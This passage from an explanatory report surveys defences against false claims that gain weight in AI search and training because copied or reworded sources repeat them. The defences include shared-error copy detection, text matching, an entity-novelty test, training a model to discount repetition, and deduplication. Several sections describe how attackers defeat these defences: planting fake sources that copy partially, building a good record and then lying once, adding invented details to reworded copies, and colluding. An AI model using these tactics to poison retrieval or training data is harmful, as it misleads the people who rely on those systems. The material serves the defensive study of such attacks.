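| Same wrong answer | 0.04% | 16% | multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7.2% | divided by 5 |

Dong and colleagues start with a 20% chance that any two sources are linked by copying. If two sources agree on ten answers and all ten are right, the chance rises to 61%. If one of the ten is wrong, it rises to 99.8%.

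A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when it is a common misconception. Suppose half of all wrong answers about Australia's capital are Sydney. Finding that two sources both say Sydney then multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. An extended version of the method allows for common errors.

### Estimating truth and copying together

Recognizing a shared mistake requires knowing which answers are wrong, but copying makes that hard to determine. The method therefore alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and estimating which sources copied, until the chosen answers stop changing. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists.

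| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
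| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source 1 lists the right employer for everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3 with a few changes, so a simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

The method weights each agreeing source's vote by the probability that it didn't copy the answer from a source already counted. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and copiers copy 80% of their answers. The first source gets 1 vote, the second gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third gets 0.68², or 0.46. Together they have 2.14 votes instead of 3. A source that is certain to be copying another still gets 0.2 of a vote, because it may have found the answer itself.

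In the first round, sources 3, 4 and 5 look almost certain to be linked, so their three votes for Washington shrink to 1.24. Sources 1 and 2 also have an estimated 87% chance of copying, but they disagree about two researchers, and Google narrowly wins with 1.3 votes. Once the method treats Google as right, sources 1 and 2 share only correct answers, so the estimated chance that they are linked falls to 18% and Google's total rises to 1.85.

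This version gets four of the five employers right. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives more weight to accurate sources, which corrects Carey's employer by the fourth round. Accuracy can also indicate which of two sources copied the other. A source is probably the copier if the answers it shares with the other source are much less accurate than the rest of its answers.

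The method can still choose the wrong answers. In the earlier example, A and B are always right, while D and E copy C, including its mistakes. A and B never disagree, so they look like copies too. With the same 80% setting, the right answers to the disputed questions get about 1.20 votes and the wrong ones 1.24. In the next round, the method would count the answers that A and B share as mistakes, which would raise the estimated probability that one copied the other. The method works better if independent sources sometimes make different mistakes, as sources 1 and 2 did.

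### Testing the method on bookstores

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
| --- | --- |
| Simple majority vote | 71% |
| Weight stores by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copying | 83% |
| Discount copying and weight by accuracy | 87% |
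| Also count similar author lists as partial agreement | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than estimating accuracy, though the two worked best together. In some artificial tests, weighting sources by accuracy without allowing for copying did worse than a simple vote. Ratings based on agreement fail in the same way. Stores that were copied often were not necessarily reliable. A vote among the ten that seemed to be copied most was right for only 58% of the books.

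The researchers also planted fake sources that all gave the same false answer about one fact. Against 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 fakes failed to sway the answer if they copied everything from one another. But six were enough when the fakes copied only half their other answers and chose the rest at random. Four were enough when one fake was right about every other fact and the others copied 80% of its answers.

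A forger can therefore succeed by building a good record and lying once. Lying repeatedly is harder, since changing five facts took more than 700 sources with the same leading fake and rate of copying.

A more basic problem for web search is that the method needs many answers from each source. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, fewer than 1% had ten or more books in common. A blog and a travel guide that both mention rats in a hotel kitchen may have no other claims in common. The method also assumes that independent sources are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

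### Showing the model one report from each group

A system can also look for copies by comparing the text of documents. Metales and colleagues measured copying in the news with a program that compares runs of five words. To test it, they edited 200 articles as newspapers often edit agency stories, removing the agency's name, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The program linked 92% of the edited copies to their originals, but none of the copies that language models had reworded.

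The researchers then tested whether removing copies protects a model that keeps learning from the news. In a simulated month of reports, each false claim came from one source and ten copies. A second model, the judge, decided which claims the first should learn. It was given either all the reports of a claim, up to ten, or only the earliest from each group of detected copies.

| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per group | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per group |
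| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 14B | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies reduced the judges' acceptance rate for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points. With phi4 as the judge, the first model also learned fewer of the false claims about invented people, 51% instead of 83%.

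The judges still accepted many false claims because the simulated program missed 8% of copies. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. Removing copies also can't help much when a judge accepts a claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had accepted nearly every claim after one report in the earlier experiment, benefited least.

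A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true ones. A rule that required two separate groups of reports let in 57% of the copied false claims and half of the true ones.

### Catching reworded copies

A reworded article usually keeps the original's names and numbers, while a reporter who investigates independently tends to add new ones. For example, the reporter who phoned the hotel inspectors might name the inspector who visited and give the date. Metales and colleagues used this difference in what they call an entity-novelty test.

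The test lists the names, dates, amounts and quotations in the later of two similar reports, then calculates what share of them is missing from the earlier one. It treats the later report as a copy if that share is below 40%. A later report with ten such details, two of them new, would score 20% and count as a copy.

The test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented names and figures, the test caught 74% of its versions.

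It did much worse on articles that journalists had based on a common source, such as an agency story or press release. It caught only 11 of 63 (17%), because the journalists had usually added details of their own. Some of those details may be real evidence, so treating all such articles as pure copies would be wrong too. But the articles still rely on one source for the claim they share.

The test also ignores what a report says about the names it contains. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" mention the same minister. A system that keeps only the earliest report in each group could therefore keep a false claim and discard its correction.

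In a more realistic test, Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both copy detectors on them. The table shows the share of false claims that two judges accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
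| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The gains were larger than in the simulation partly because the program could link a copy to any other copy it had already found. The result for ordinary copies is too favorable because the researchers selected those articles with the same text-matching program. The judges also read only the inserted claim and the outlet's name. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 points with phi4 and by 10 points with Llama 3.2, which had accepted many true claims, as well as false ones, because they were repeated.

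Copy removal did almost nothing against collusion, in which two sources agree to publish the same false claim but write their own reports. Neither copies the other, so the detectors have no copying to find. The rule requiring two separate groups accepted 99% of these claims.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a related limit for groups of AI agents that share one fixed representation of the evidence. Under its conditions, no statistic of the agents' outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Without further assumptions, only judgments from outside the group can do so. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the article's text, for example at who owns each outlet, when each report appeared and whether the reports share errors.

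### Training a model to ignore repeated text

Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead of the documents. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B to answer as an unchanged copy did when no table was repeated. The training used 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about invented entities, with and without one of the tables repeated. It penalized the trained copy for departing from the unchanged copy's answers, and 80% of that penalty applied to cases with a repeated table.

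In conflicts between a government table and one with no source, combining the training with a prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points, or by 79.2%. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of its original level. In conflicts between the government and social media users, its preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

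The experiment tested one small model on identical tables, so it doesn't show whether the training would work on reworded copies. The training may also cause the model to discount real support. After training, the effect of two users each posting a table was closer to that of one table naming both users. That makes sense for identical tables, but a second witness who gives a separate account should count for more.

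Deleting the repeated table would have solved the problem in this experiment. Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to find in real systems, and that a system should consider their sources before removing them. If it always keeps the first copy it finds, it might keep a gossip blog's version and discard one from a news agency that had checked the story.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

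Even a perfect list of sources doesn't show how much weight to give each report. Suppose a newspaper sends three reporters to the hotel on different days, and each inspects the kitchen without consulting the others. Their errors may be independent even though they share a publisher, so counting the newspaper only once could discard two useful reports.

Shao and colleagues calculated how much error this mistake causes. In their experiment, two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0 when their errors were independent to 1 when the reports were copies. The second column shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing ones. The remaining columns show each rule's error, measured as the average squared distance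 from the exact probability.

| Correlation | True weight of three agreeing reports | Error from counting every report | Error from counting each source's earliest report | Error from counting each source's majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a correlation of 0.3, it adds the equivalent of 0.53 of an independent report, and the third adds only 0.18.

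When each source is counted once, accuracy also depends on how its single vote is chosen. The earliest-report rule counts a source as a no if its first report is a no, even if two later reports are a yes. Taking the majority of the source's reports avoids this, and it was the most accurate of the three rules at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

Shao and colleagues then told models to use only each source's earliest report. This rule is inaccurate when errors are independent. For example, if all six reports agree and the claim starts at even odds, the correct probability is 97.6%, but the rule gives 77.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 cases with independent errors, which raised their average error from practically zero to 0.044.

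The same instruction had different effects on weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The rule increased its error by 0.0295 when the reports were independent but reduced it by 0.0302 when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. Without the instruction, it had often repeated the starting probability instead of using the reports, so even using them imperfectly helped.

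A more careful instruction was safer. It told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing, that original reports from one source may still add something, and that it should avoid counting them too much or too little. This instruction never increased the error by more than 0.0002 in these four models. But with copies, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.0027, much less than the strict rule did.

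The researchers gave the models the exact correlation, which a search system wouldn't know. In a smaller follow-up, they described the dependence only in words. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, which is still fairly close. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model with and without an instruction on questions whose answers are known, and keeping the instruction only if it improves accuracy enough to justify the cost.

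### Removing duplicates from training data

Developers can also remove copies before training. Metales and colleagues note that this is an existing technique for reducing memorization. In the earlier example of 100 passages, removing 80 copies changed a 90% majority for one answer into a tie. But removing only near-identical text leaves most rewordings in place.

There is little direct evidence that removing duplicates stops models from learning false claims. In the simulated month of news, a small model trained on every report learned 86% of the copied false claims about invented people. A model trained on only the first report of each claim learned 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The training also replayed claims the model had already accepted, so even a claim accepted from a single report could appear in training again.

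These claims also had no accurate text to compete with. Removing copies should help more when other documents give the right answer, because it reduces the false claim's share of the text. In a data void, the one remaining document may still be all the model has to learn from.

### Searching for variety or disagreement

Some search systems choose varied documents to avoid repetition. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps four small models answer questions about fictional events. Each model saw one document, several copies or rewordings of it, or documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedias.

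Five documents from different genres raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points compared with one document. Five copies or rewordings changed it by no more than 3.5 points. In one model, the gain from different genres persisted even when the researchers removed documents that contained the exact answer or a close match.

Some of the gain may have come from clearer documents rather than variety. Given a single encyclopedia article, the models were right 80% of the time, compared with 53% for a social media post. More importantly, every document supported the right answer. Varied documents helped the models find that answer, but five varied documents might also make a false answer easier to find. The lack of disagreement may also explain why copies had so little effect here but more in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, where two answers conflicted.

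Many systems measure variety by similarity, giving a lower score to a page that resembles one they have already chosen. But an independent confirmation also resembles the original. Metales and colleagues found that, when measured by embeddings, independent reports of the same event were almost as similar to the original as rewordings were. A system that filters out rewordings this way could easily discard the best evidence too.

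Another approach is to search for both a claim and its negation, as Naphade did for the GroupQA dataset. This should make a model less likely to see only one side. But for 313 of 1,948 questions (16%), the process didn't find a usable page on each side, even though the questions were meant to be controversial. It would probably fail more often in a data void, where nobody may have written a rebuttal.

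Searching for both sides can also create a false balance. The remaining questions had an average of 4.54 pages for "yes" and 4.67 for "no". These averages are close partly because of how the search worked, so they are a poor measure of the evidence. A model that counted pages could treat a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, as open.

### Voting when most documents are sound

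Robust aggregation combines documents so that a few bad ones have limited influence. For instance, a system can answer the question from each document separately and take a majority vote among the answers. If three of ten pages are false and the other seven agree on the truth, the vote gives the right answer.

The method fails when most of the pages are false. In the earlier data void, 40 pages repeated a false claim and four corrected it. If a search picks five of the 44 at random, corrections make up the majority only 0.3% of the time. Removing copies first could reverse the result, because the 40 pages might count as one source against four. But if all four corrections copied a single fact-check, the vote would tie at one each.

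Some recent systems reward agreement without checking whether it is independent. *CARA* (2026) has several agents search the same network of linked information and gives more weight to evidence that more than one of them finds. This can make a search less dependent on one agent's choices, but if ten agents find the same page, they have confirmed only that it is relevant.

*EvidentialRAG* (2026) presents a system that uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence, to combine several passages and calculate how much they conflict. The theory's standard rule assumes that the evidence is distinct, so without a correction for overlap, copies would still count more than they should. A measure of conflict also can't reveal a false claim that every passage supports.

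The defences below need different information, so a system can combine them. For example, it can remove copies before voting, then use source ratings to decide which remaining claims need another search.

| Defence | What it needs to know | What it costs | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared-error analysis | Many answers from each source to the same questions | More computation, and accurate sources that always agree may look like copies | Fakes that copy only some answers, or sources with no record to compare |
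| Text matching, with one report per group | The text and date of each report | 0.5 to 4.2 points of accepted true claims in the simulation | Rewording, or a single missed copy |
| Entity-novelty test | The names, figures and quotations in each report | 2.4 to 10 points of accepted true claims on real articles, when combined with text matching | Invented details, journalists' own additions, or collusion |
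| Training to ignore repetition | The model's weights and examples of repeated text | Further training, and some of the model's preference for better sources | Possibly reworded copies, which remain untested |
| Counting each source once | Which reports share a source, and how closely their errors are related | Discarded evidence when reports err independently | One source that appears under several names |
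| Source labels from a stronger model | The pages' citations and origins | An extra reading by that model | Missing citations or a wrong label |
| Outside reliability ratings | Each source's general record | Work by raters, and unfair treatment of unrated sources | Enough copies, or a trusted source's mistake |
| Removing duplicates from training data | Which training documents match | Processing the whole collection | Rewording, or a false claim with no competing text |
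| Searching for variety | How similar the documents are | Independent confirmations that resemble the original | One claim presented in several genres |
| Searching for disagreement | How to state the opposite claim | An extra search, and a risk of false balance | A lack of published rebuttals |
| Robust voting | That most of the documents are sound | A separate answer from each document | A majority made up of copies or colluding sources |
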